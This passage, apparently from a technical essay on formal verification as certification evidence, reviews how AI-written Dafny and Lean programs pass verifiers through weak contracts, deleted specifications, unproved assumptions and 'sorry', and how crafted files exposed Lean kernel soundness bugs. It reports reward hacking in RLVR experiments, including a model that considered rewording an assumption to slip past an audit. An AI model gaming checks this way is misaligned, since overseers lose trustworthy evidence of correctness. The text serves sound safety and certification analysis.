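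For two of the benchmarks, Dafny translated the programs into Rust, and VCG added no unverified code to connect the components. Vempaty and colleagues then ran hidden tests on the programs in which every component was verified:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest (LC part) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

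VCG was far more selective than the first pipeline. Fewer than a quarter of the VeriContest attempts ended in a fully verified program, and about one in seven of those programs still failed.

A weak specification is the most obvious of several possible explanations. Dafny's translation into Rust could introduce an error, and so could the code that passes test inputs to the program. Components that each meet their own contract might not work together. A program could also run out of time, or the test could be wrong, as many of the tests in SWE-bench were. Vempaty and colleagues list these possibilities but do not estimate how many failures each one caused, so 11.48 and 14.82 percent are not rates of bad specifications. The cause matters less to a certification authority, because if the tests are right, 353 programs with complete proofs do not work as intended.

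Hidden tests can also miss weak specifications. Suppose a model writes a correct Max method but proves only that the result is in the list. The program passes every test, and those tests are the only evidence that it finds the largest number. If an agent later edits the method to return the first number in the list, the proof will still succeed.

### Testing the postcondition itself

VeriContest, a benchmark of 946 problems by Xie and colleagues (2026), includes a check called Post2Exe that looks for this kind of weakness. It turns the postcondition into a small program that answers true or false, then runs it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. For the list 5, 3, 7, the check could give these results:

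| Postcondition | 7 (right) | 5 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | 8 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r is not negative | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| r is in the list | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| no number in the list exceeds r | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| r is in the list and no number exceeds it | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Only the last postcondition is adequate. But the second and third would also pass if 0 were the only wrong output tried, so the check depends heavily on which wrong outputs are used.

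Vempaty and colleagues ran VeriContest's full set of checks on the 1,316 VCG programs that had a complete proof and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7 percent) passed every check. That is about 35 percent of all 1,545 fully verified programs.

Some of the 781 failures may not be due to weak postconditions, because the full set also requires a precondition equivalent to the correct one. Preconditions should be checked separately, since an overly strict one can let a wrong method pass. If the precondition requires a non-empty list containing only zeros, a method that always returns zero satisfies the strong version of MaxCorrect. Dafny would require any verified caller to prove that its list meets this condition, but nothing enforces it when the input comes from a sensor or a person. A precondition looser than the correct one also fails the equivalence check, even though the proof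 then covers more inputs than necessary.

Like any test oracle, the known answers in Post2Exe can contain the same mistake as the contract. According to *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), making a logical statement executable may also weaken it, for example by replacing a claim about all integers with a claim about a few of them. The paper cites Harmonic's 2025 report of errors in 10 percent of the specifications in Verina, a benchmark whose developers had already validated them with tests.

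### Changing the code or the contract

An engineer can test a contract the same way as a test suite, by planting a fault in the program and running the verifier again. If the limiter's contract requires only that the result lie between −25 and 25, the engineer can replace the last line, "return a", with "return 0", and Dafny will still accept the program. The contract evidently does not constrain what the limiter does with permitted commands. Under the three-case contract, Dafny rejects the same change.

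This method needs no list of right answers, but its results can be misleading. Dafny may reject the altered program only because an old loop invariant no longer fits it, which makes the contract look stronger than it is. It may also accept a change that makes no difference to the program's behaviour, which makes the contract look weaker than it is. And if the code and the contract share a wrong limit, Dafny will reject every change that alters the result, and the contract will look excellent.

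The AlgoVeri benchmark, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, includes a related check that alters the specification. For some of the harder problems, they split the specification into clauses, proved in Lean that each clause can be satisfied, and showed that dropping any clause would permit unintended behaviour. For example, a specification for sorting says that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. Without the second clause, a program could return 1, 2, 3 for every input. The check confirms that every clause is necessary, but it does not reveal missing clauses.

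When a function should have exactly one right answer for each input, a verifier can also search for gaps in the contract. Let S(a, r) mean that the contract allows result r for input a. The verifier tries to prove that

S(a, r₁) ∧ S(a, r₂) → r₁ = r₂

for every a, r₁ and r₂, which means that the contract never allows two different results. The contract "r is not negative" fails at once, because it allows both 0 and 1. The engineer also has to show that the contract allows at least one result for each input, since a contradictory contract allows none and passes automatically. This automates part of the completeness analysis that DO-333 requires. It does not suit a function that may return any of several good answers, such as a route planner.

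### When experts write the contract

One way to stop a model from writing a weak contract is to give it a finished one. AlgoVeri does this for 77 textbook algorithms. Experts wrote equivalent specifications in Dafny, in Lean and in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and the model supplies only the code and the proof. After the verifier accepts a program, a second language model judges whether it really implements the requested algorithm. The table gives the share of the 77 problems that two models solved before and after this screening:

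| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash, verified | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3 Flash, verified and screened | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, verified | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, verified and screened | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

The screening removed 12 of Gemini's 43 verified Dafny programs and 9 of Codex's 18 verified Lean programs. Newer models will probably solve more of the problems, but their programs would still need screening. Zhao and colleagues found two reasons for the rejections.

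Some programs passed verification by bypassing the proof. Dafny has an "assume" statement like SPARK's, and if a program assumes a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, Dafny accepts any code because everything follows from a contradiction. Lean's keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. A good contract doesn't prevent these tricks, but a search of the program text can find them. AxDafny, a system described by Vempaty and colleagues, rejects constructs that bypass the proof, as well as missing or trivially true postconditions. A certified project would need a complete list of the constructs that bypass the proof in its verifier.

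Other programs implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested. One problem asked for union-find, a method of recording which items belong to the same group, with path compression, which makes it faster. The contract specifies only the results, which are the same without path compression, so the verifier correctly accepted the simpler program. The difference in speed could matter on a flight computer, because a correct answer that arrives late can be as harmful as a wrong one. DO-178C addresses timing through a separate analysis of worst-case execution time.

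The screening is less reliable than the proofs because the judge is a language model, which may accept bad programs or reject good ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the screening as a sanity check and rely mainly on the verifier. Without a check of this kind, a model trained on the verifier's results would get the same reward for cheating as for an honest proof.

Zhao and colleagues rely mainly on expert review to check the specifications themselves. That works well for sorting, because every expert knows what a sorted list is. The limiter is harder to review because its 25-degree limit depends on the loads that one particular tail can bear, and a reviewer can check the number only against the higher-level requirement. Reviewers also have to read the definition of every predicate in the contract, because even one with a reassuring name like MaxCorrect can be so weak that almost any program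 satisfies it.

How much work this saves depends on the function. A contract for sorting takes two lines, while a fast sorting program and its proof can take hundreds, so a reviewer who trusts the verifier can skip nearly all of the text. For a function as short as the limiter, this saves almost no work.

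## Training a model on a verifier's verdicts

A weak contract does more harm when the verifier's verdict also trains the model that writes the code. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier checks thousands of the model's programs, and each update makes the model more likely to write whatever passed. This is a good way to teach a model to write correct programs, but it also teaches the model any other way of passing that it happens to find.

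### How the training works

The experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or close variants of it. One round goes like this:

1. The trainer picks a task, such as the limiter with its contract, and the model writes a group of programs for it, perhaps eight. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. The verifier checks each program. In the simplest scheme, the reward r is 1 for an accepted program and 0 for a rejected one.
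3. The trainer computes the advantage of each program, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation: A = (r − mean) / sd.
4. The trainer adjusts the model's parameters so that programs with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. A cap limits how far one update can move the model.

If one of the eight programs passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The passing program gets an advantage of about 2.65, and each of the other seven gets about −0.38. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

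A task is therefore useful only if the model's programs sometimes pass and sometimes fail. If each program in a group of K passes independently with probability p, the group contains both results with probability 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K. For a group of eight, this probability is 99 percent when p is 0.5, but only about 8 percent when p is 0.01 or 0.99.

This calculation treats a false accept the same as a correct program. Suppose the five-test suite scores eight limiters. Seven don't compile, and the eighth passes despite having 30 typed in place of 25. The faulty limiter gets the full advantage of 2.65. If instead four limiters are correct and four have the typo, all eight pass and the update does nothing to discourage the mistake.

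### A 7B model and Dafny's verdicts

A proof checker should be a better source of reward than five tests. Tan (2026) tested this with Dafny in his MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. He started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and a set of programming problems already translated into Dafny. Each prompt contained a contract, an empty method for the model to fill in and, usually, an English description. Tan trained on 618 of the problems and held back 265 for validation.

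A program earned a reward of 1.0 if it built and verified, 0.1 if it built but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. To prevent the obvious ways to cheat, Tan used an automatic check that gave no reward if the model had changed the original preconditions or postconditions, ignoring differences in spacing. The check also rejected the statement "assume false" and the annotation that switches verification off.

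The average reward on the held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. By the end of the run, after about 200,000 calls to the verifier, it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on the training problems had reached 0.752.

Code that built but failed verification earned partial credit, so these averages can overstate the share of programs that verified. An average of 0.581 requires that between 53 and 58 percent of the programs verified, so most of the final reward came from programs that Dafny accepted. The starting average of 0.022 could have come entirely from programs that built but failed verification.

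Tan then read what the model had written for five held-out prompts, logged each time he ran the validation. The programs had become short and changed little from one checkpoint to the next. For a problem called Cowbell Packing, the contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned a constant. Without its precondition and with some names changed, the program is:

```
method CowbellPacking(cows: int, boxes: int, sizes: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
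  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

In a problem about the area of a farm, the prompt included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it (again simplified):

```
function FarmArea(w: int, h: int): int { w * h - w - h + 1 }

method Farm(w: int, h: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == FarmArea(w, h)
{
  r := FarmArea(w, h);
}
```

Neither program alters its contract, so the check for altered contracts had nothing to find.

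Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but only the cowbell program is a false accept. It fails in the same way as the limiter that always returns zero. The farm program is correct if the helper's formula is correct, and a sensible engineer might write the same line. The thesis counts it as a failure because Tan wanted the model to learn to work out algorithms, which it doesn't learn by calling a ready-made function. An assessor would only need to check whether the formula gives the right area. The limiter's three-case contract shows the answer just as plainly, and this does no harm.

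Five of the 265 prompts are enough to show how the model could earn its reward, but not how much of the 0.581 it earned this way. Tan presents the inspection as a diagnosis and does not estimate that amount.

### Cleaner tasks and a harder problem

Tan next tried to remove the bad specifications. He had Claude Opus 4.5 score all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark that had supplied his first set, rating each from 0 to 3 for faithfulness to the English description, how much of the solution it gave away, and difficulty. Filtering on these scores left 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from this benchmark that he had used in the first run. Some of the discarded tasks were just too easy, so these counts don't measure how many specifications were bad. The filter also relied on one language model's judgment and may have let weak contracts through.

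Training the 7B model on the cleaner tasks went much worse. The held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097 by the end. The reward on the training tasks also fell, from 0.197 at the best checkpoint to 0.090 at the last, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. Tan's explanation is that the filter had removed many of the easy rewards, which left more groups in which every program failed.

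In a third experiment, Tan let the model see Dafny's error messages and try again, up to four times. A success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75. Altering the specification or bypassing the proof now carried a penalty of 0.5. Tan also switched to a larger model, with 30 billion parameters.

| Run | Model | What the score measures | Before | Best | End |
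|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 7B | Average reward, one attempt | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered tasks | 7B | Average reward, one attempt | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Filtered tasks with feedback | 30B | Share verified within four attempts | 0.054 | 0.325 | 0.311 |

Tan writes in his thesis's abstract that training with feedback improved the verified pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 percent, but the two numbers come from different models and measure different things. The 9.7 is the small model's average reward for one attempt. Because the reward includes partial credit, it may be that none of the programs verified. The 31.1 is the percentage of tasks for which the large model produced a verified program in up to four attempts. Tan acknowledges in the text that he changed several things at once and that the gain is not a clean estimate of the effect of feedback. A fairer figure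 is the large model's own improvement, from 5.4 to 31.1 percent.

Even that improvement had little to do with the model learning to repair proofs. In the validation logs, 87 of the 90 successful runs passed verification on the first attempt. Of the 233 runs that failed the first attempt, three passed later.

### Rewarding stronger specifications

Tan's model received its contracts ready-made. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models on the reverse task of writing a specification for a given program. They first rewarded specifications that compiled and that Dafny could prove the program met. The share that verified went up, but the specifications got worse because the models replaced hard-to-prove clauses with trivial ones.

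Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny decides this with two proofs. Write P and Q for the reference's precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ for the model's:

- P → P′: the model's specification covers every input that the reference covers.
- P → (Q′ → Q): on those inputs, any result that the model's postcondition permits is also one that the reference permits.

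If the three-case contract is the reference for the limiter, a model that writes only the postcondition −25 ≤ r ≤ 25 fails the second proof, because that postcondition allows a result of 0 for a command of 10 degrees and the reference does not. A self-contradictory postcondition would pass the second proof, but Dafny could not prove that the program meets it. The new reward therefore works only when combined with the old one.

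With the added reward, slightly fewer specifications passed the verifier, but their quality stopped falling. On 300 programs, each assembled from several functions, the largest model's share of verified specifications rose from 8.3 percent before reinforcement learning to 14.0 percent after it. The share at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7 to 7.7 percent.

The method needs a reference specification, which Yan and colleagues name as a limitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications for their training data, and Dafny checked only that the programs met them. If a reference requires only that the result is not negative, a specification with exactly the same requirement earns the full reward.

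A specification derived from code can also inherit the code's mistakes. If the limiter's code has 30 where it should have 25, a model could write a specification that also has 30, and Dafny would accept the code. Yan and colleagues tested their model on six common kinds of bug, which is too few to rely on. In three of them, the model described what the code should have done, so Dafny rejected the buggy program.

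### Rewarding partial proofs and auditing the result

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, address both of Tan's difficulties: groups in which every attempt fails, and the incentive to cheat. Their model works as an agent that can run the verifier, read the errors, execute the program and submit several times within 20 turns. Only the best submission counts.

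To address the first difficulty, Ma and colleagues replace the pass/fail reward with a score for progress. A verifier breaks a program and its contract into small proof obligations, such as showing that an array index stays within bounds or that a loop ends. The score is a weighted share of the obligations proved for a submission. They count the obligations before the model starts, using the task's own specification, so the model can't raise its share by substituting easier ones. In one logged episode, four successive submissions scored 0.33, 0.67, 1.0 and 3.0, where a pass/fail reward would have given the first three zero.

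For the second difficulty, an audit can overrule the verifier. It checks that the specification is unchanged and that the program contains no statement that makes the verifier accept something without proof. The resulting scores are:

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Completes the proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Proves part of it honestly | 0 to 1 |
| Passes the verifier after altering the specification | −1 to 0 |
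| Submits nothing | −1.5 |
| Uses an unproved assumption | −2 or less |

Logged episodes show that the audit was needed. In one, the model submitted an essentially empty program. Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove, but the audit rejected the program because the model had deleted the specification. In another, the task's contract was impossible to satisfy, as in the ImpossibleBench tests. The model identified this and inserted an assumption that made the proof succeed, and the verifier reported that every obligation had been met. The audit rejected the submission, and in its next turn the model discussed whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

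Training raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people, from 66.1 to 93.5 percent. An otherwise identical run with a pass/fail reward reached 71.0 percent. Both results are somewhat inflated because Ma and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks. The comparison is still fair, since they chose both checkpoints the same way. The 93.5 percent figure measures how often the verifier accepted the model's output against an intact specification, and it doesn't show that the specifications captured what anyone needed.

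One of their experiments did use a check besides the verifier. They gave the agent real bug reports from the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and asked it to repair the Python project and to write a separate verified program that models the behaviour the repair should produce. They judged the repairs by the projects' own tests, which the agent never saw. Training raised the pass rate for repairs on the 109 held-out cases from 59.6 to 72.5 percent. At the checkpoint with the best repairs, 87.2 percent of the accompanying programs verified. So in at least 16 of the held-out cases, the program verified but the repair failed its tests.

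The verifier is not at fault, because it checked a proof about a model of the software and never examined the repair. Either the repair did not match the model or the model was wrong. Some of the tests may also be wrong, as OpenAI's audit of that benchmark showed. An applicant who proves properties of a model of the flight software must likewise show that the model is correct and that the software matches it.

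### How training changes the false-accept rate

Researchers disagree about how much a verifier's mistakes matter in training. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some results suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works despite false accepts, even with verifier noise of up to 20 percent, and that any cheating comes from the model's earlier training. Other results suggest that RLVR amplifies cheating that was initially rare.

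Much of the disagreement may depend on whether the verifier's mistakes follow a pattern. If a verifier accepted wrong programs at random, each with a 2 percent probability, no kind of wrong program would earn more reward on average than any other. Correct programs would still earn far more, so training would favour them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat errors as random in this way, with one rate for false accepts and another for false rejects, and derive corrections that improve training.

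Real verifiers aren't like that. The five-test suite accepts the limiter with 30 every time. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that models can exploit this kind of regularity. They asked models for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the verifier checked only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly. Models trained with RLVR, such as GPT-5, tended to list each train's direction instead, while models without that training, such as GPT-4.5, did not. The equivalent limiter would contain the five test commands and their expected answers.

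The number of tasks that share a weakness may also matter. *Wrong the Same Way* holds the false-accept rate fixed and varies how many prompts accept the same wrong answer. According to its title, sharing can both suppress and amplify cheating. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses an artificial setting in which the true reward can be computed exactly. In every repetition, training on a verifier that erred towards acceptance produced lower true reward than training on the exact reward.

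Training a model can raise f, the share of its wrong programs that the verifier accepts, even if the verifier does not change. For example, if 2 percent of the model's wrong programs have a defect that the verifier always misses, and the verifier rejects all the others, f is 0.02. If training then makes that defect more common, so that half of the wrong programs have it, f rises to 0.5.

The earlier example assumed that 90 percent of submitted programs were correct and that the verifier accepted 95 percent of those. With f at 0.5, the share of accepted programs that are wrong becomes

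0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.055,

or about 5.5 percent, compared with 0.23 percent before. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure of the strength of the evidence drops from 0.96 to 0.31.

Training should also raise the share of correct programs, which has the opposite effect. But that share would have to rise from 90 to about 99.6 percent to get back to 0.23 percent with f at 0.5. All these inputs are made up for illustration, and nobody has measured f before and after training for a verifier used in certification. But the calculation shows that a model can produce correct programs more often while a pass from its verifier becomes weaker evidence of correctness.

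### Retries

A fixed model can exploit a verifier too, simply by trying again. Consider a task that the model cannot solve, so that every program it writes is wrong. If the verifier accepts each one independently with probability 0.02, the probability that at least one of 100 tries passes is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

The verifier will probably reject the first try, so the engineers learn that something is wrong, but after 100 tries it will probably have accepted an incorrect program.

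Allowing more tries can greatly increase the share of accepted programs that are wrong across a whole project. In a hypothetical project of 100 functions, the model always gets the same 90 right and the other 10 wrong. With one try per function, the verifier accepts about 85.5 correct programs and 0.2 wrong ones on average, so 0.23 percent of the accepted programs are wrong. With the same model and verifier but up to 100 tries per function, it accepts practically all 90 correct programs and an average of 8.7 wrong ones, so 8.8 percent of the accepted programs are wrong.

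The figure of 0.87 assumes that the tries are independent, which is a strong assumption. A model that repeats one mistake gets the same verdict each time, so 100 tries may be no worse than one. With an agent that reads the error messages and edits its program in response, the result could be worse than 0.87.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied retries on HumanEval and MBPP, whose tests have gaps. They point out that resampling cannot reduce the probability of a false accept, so false accepts limit accuracy however much computing power is available. When they counted the harm from false accepts, the best number of tries was often below ten. They also found that weaker models, which need more tries, produce more false accepts.

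An assessor therefore needs to know how many programs the verifier rejected before it accepted this one. A final report that shows only the pass leaves this out.

### Can the same verifier also supply the evidence?

A company might train its model on a prover's verdicts and later offer the same prover's acceptance to a certification authority. There is a good argument that this is harmless. A sound verifier never accepts a program that violates its specification. If the specification is also adequate, meaning that every program satisfying it does what people need, then there are no false accepts, and f in the formula stays zero after any amount of training and any number of retries. Rideau and Leroy's theorem about their validator gives a guarantee of this kind.

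The argument is valid, and it applies to the limiter if the command is a whole number, engineers write and lock the three-case contract, the build rejects any unproved assumption, and the prover has no bug. Under these favourable conditions, a model could train against the prover for years without finding a wrong limiter that passes. Timing and compilation would still need their own evidence.

Each of these conditions can fail. The cowbell contract was inadequate, so Dafny correctly accepted the constant zero. The verifier did not reject the unproved assumption in Ma and colleagues' log. A bug in the prover would be a third source of failure. Yan and colleagues write that Dafny will never accept an invalid specification, which is true of the method Dafny is based on but is an assumption about the software. A test suite meets the conditions only in the rare case where it can cover every input.

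Training matters because it searches for the places where a condition fails. A human programmer given the cowbell contract would probably read the description, solve the problem and never notice how little the contract required, so the defect would do no harm. RLVR removes that protection, because the constant zero is easier to find than the solution and earns the same reward. A contract that works for human programmers may therefore be too weak for a model trained on the prover's verdicts.

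In the aviation rules, DO-330's note on checking one tool's output with another says that a single error must not affect both tools. If a gap in the prover has influenced what the model learned in training, the model tends to make the mistakes that the prover misses. The two tools then share an error even though nobody copied anything between them.

The same prover can be used for both training and certification if strong evidence, independent of the model's scores, shows that the prover is sound and the contract is correct. If that evidence is weak, the applicant needs a check that wasn't used in training.

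### Checks withheld from training

Testing a model on tasks withheld from training is not enough to reveal that it is exploiting weak contracts. Tan's 265 validation problems were not used in the updates, yet the reward on them rose to 0.581 because they had the same kinds of weak contract and the same verifier as the training problems. A person discovered the constant zero by reading the code.

Training favours whatever passes a check, even when the model never sees the check. When Ma and colleagues train a model to complete proofs, they insert intermediate facts from a reference proof into the model's program and test whether it can establish them. The model never sees these probes, but they contribute to its reward. The audit has the same limitation. It rejected between 10 and 45 percent of submissions at first, depending on the model, and its rejections fell to nearly zero for the largest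 one. The most likely reason is that the model stopped cheating, but rejections would also fall if it had moved on to tricks missing from the audit's list. Ma and colleagues say that the check for unproved assumptions is only as strong as that list.

A withheld check has to differ from the reward in what it can detect. Good candidates for a model trained on Dafny's verdicts are tests that engineers derive from the English requirement, the planted-fault method for contracts, and a review of a random sample of accepted programs. A second prover given the same contract would catch bugs in the first prover but would also accept the program that always returns zero.

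Developers can also look for gaps before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, or feeding it many generated outputs to find wrong ones that it accepts. This resembles the tests that qualify a prover for aviation, and it works best for gaps that people can anticipate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) instead describes a method that audits some of the model's answers during training and uses the results to correct the updates. In simple simulated problems, this reduced cheating and increased correctness. Any audit used this way becomes part of the reward, so the applicant would need a new audit as evidence.

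In the same example, suppose a withheld check rejects nine in ten of the wrong programs that pass the prover, and no correct ones. The combined f falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the share of accepted programs that are wrong falls from 5.5 percent to about 0.6 percent. This benefit lasts only while nobody optimises against the check. If the agent may revise its program whenever the withheld check fails, then on a task it cannot solve, it has a 40 percent chance of getting a wrong program accepted within ten independent tries. The benefit also erodes, though more slowly, if the developers keep retraining the model until it does well on the withheld check.

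## The 2026 soundness bugs in the Lean proof checker

If a company trains a model on a prover's verdicts, it can still rely on those verdicts only if the prover never accepts an invalid proof. Proof assistants such as Lean should come closest to meeting this condition, because a small kernel checks every step. In June 2026, Lean's home page claimed that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". Between July and September, Lean's developers fixed a series of faults that allowed a false theorem in a specially built file to be accepted as proved. People working with AI models had found at least five of these faults.

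### What the kernel checks

In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. Just as 25 has the type "integer", a proof that 25 is less than 30 has the type "25 < 30". The kernel works out the type of a proposed proof and compares it with the theorem. Programs called tactics search for proofs, and the kernel checks the expressions they produce.

False is a proposition that has no proof, and any proposition follows from it. If a kernel accepted a proof of False, one more line would prove that the limiter with 30 mistyped for 25 never returns more than 25 degrees, and another line would prove the opposite. People who test a kernel therefore look for a proof of False.

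A fault of this kind invalidates only the proofs that use it, so it does not make existing theorems wrong. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history. But people who want true theorems have little reason to send the kernel malformed definitions, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the kernel would reject invalid proofs from a producer that is looking for bugs to exploit.

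A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. These metaprograms let users add notation and proof methods, but a malicious one can tamper with the process in which the kernel is running. A separate tool, comparator, guards against this. The user supplies a trusted file that states the theorem, which for the limiter would contain the three-case contract. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data, which cannot run code. It then checks that the theorem still matches the one in the trusted file and that the proof uses only permitted axioms (statements accepted without proof). It also has the kernel check the proof again in a clean process.

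Users can add a second kernel to this check. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another, lean4lean, is written in Lean.

### From a clean search to a false theorem

In March 2026, Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for proofs of False and found seven in Rocq, the proof assistant used to verify CompCert, but none in Lean's official kernel. One was found in Lean's kernel four months later.

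Patrick Hulin then found a soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the 22 July release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026). The kernel failed to check that one kind of definition contained no undefined variables. Only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

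Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that, starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and multiplying odd numbers by three and adding one eventually leads to 1. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Kumar had produced his apparent disproof with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained the fault in a postmortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users define a new type by listing the ways to build its values. The definition may be nested, like that of a tree containing a list of smaller trees. To handle nested definitions, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the original had a parameter that none of its contents used, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel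 never checked what the user had supplied for it.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2. Comparator did not protect against the bug, because the export preserved the bad definition and the official kernel repeated the error in the clean process.

The fault was also easier to notice because any mathematician would suspect a sudden refutation of the Collatz conjecture. But a false theorem about the limiter would look exactly like a true one, and engineers would expect its proof to succeed.

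### The August and September fixes

The developers then examined the rest of the kernel. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve kernel changes. Besides the two July fixes, three of the changes repaired soundness bugs. One of these bugs could have caused comparator to accept an invalid proof unless the user had added another kernel. Most of the other changes added checks as a precaution.

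Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more routes to a proof of False, each relying on a quite different fault. He had found them with the company's internal models. Lean 4.33.1 fixed all three faults on 21 August, and the regular release 4.34.0 included the same fixes on 14 September.

One bug was in the way the kernel stored the results of its equality tests. The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions that it had already found equal. After finding that a equals b and b equals c, it would treat a and c as equal, even if a direct test would have failed. Each positive result was correct, but whether the kernel recognised two expressions as equal now depended on the order of its tests. A crafted file used this inconsistency to create a definition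 whose stated type disagreed with the way it computed.

Another bug was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. When the kernel couldn't determine this, the test returned false instead of rejecting the expression. This bypassed a safeguard that stops users from extracting data from a proof as if it were an ordinary value.

The third bug was in the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for the kernel and other Lean programs. The runtime counts the references to each object in a 32-bit number, which wraps round to zero after about 4.3 billion. A file could trigger this on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The kernel would then use memory that the runtime had already released, and could give a wrong verdict even if its own logic was correct.

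Version 4.33.1 also requires a newer release of GMP, the library that Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers, because older releases contain bugs that can produce wrong results. Lean's portable Linux versions had included one of the older releases.

According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0, only deliberately constructed input triggers Selsam's three faults, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source but not for people who check only their own work. A coding agent is an untrusted source, particularly if its training rewarded it for every proof the kernel accepted.

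### What a second kernel caught

The table shows how separate checking would have dealt with the five faults whose finders are named. A dash means Lean's developers have not reported a result. Comparator uses the official kernel unless the user adds another, so it would probably have accepted a proof based on any of Selsam's three faults.

| Fault | Comparator with the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
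|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined variables (4.32.1) | Safe | – | – |
| Nested definitions (4.32.2) | Fooled | Safe, but a week-old version was fooled | Affected |
| Remembered equalities (4.33.1) | Probably fooled | Safe | – |
| Test for propositions (4.33.1) | Probably fooled | Fooled | Believed safe |
| Reference count (4.33.1) | Probably fooled | Safe | – |

A second kernel helps. A June talk by Lean, given before any of these fixes, argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. On two occasions, however, two kernels accepted the same false proof.

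Kumar's file passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda by using an unrelated bug in each. Nanoda did check the parameter that the official kernel ignored, but it failed to verify a type name elsewhere in the proof. The file put an expression there that the old nanoda accepted and the official kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before the report to Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such a bug.

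Assuming that two checkers fail independently is no safer than assuming the same of separately written versions of a program. A producer that can exploit a bug in each checker can put both exploits in one file, which both checkers will then accept every time.

The false proof based on the test for propositions also passed nanoda, apparently because both kernels contained the same mistake. The lean4lean checker shared the fault in handling nested definitions because its code for them was adapted from the official kernel, so writing a checker in another language gives little protection against errors in a method the programmer copies.

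A project could require all three kernels to accept a proof. If all three were up to date, at least one would probably have rejected the proof that exploited each of the last four faults in the table. But Kumar's file would probably have passed all three if the copy of nanoda was a week old, and nobody built any of these proofs to defeat three kernels at once.

### Errors that the kernel never sees

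Verified software can also fail its users even when its proofs are valid. lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. In the March talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described the result as "Not tested. Proved." One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, although lean-zip has other proofs about the compression method itself.

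Gopinathan describes testing it in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then had the agent test the program with fuzzers. After about 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two faults elsewhere.

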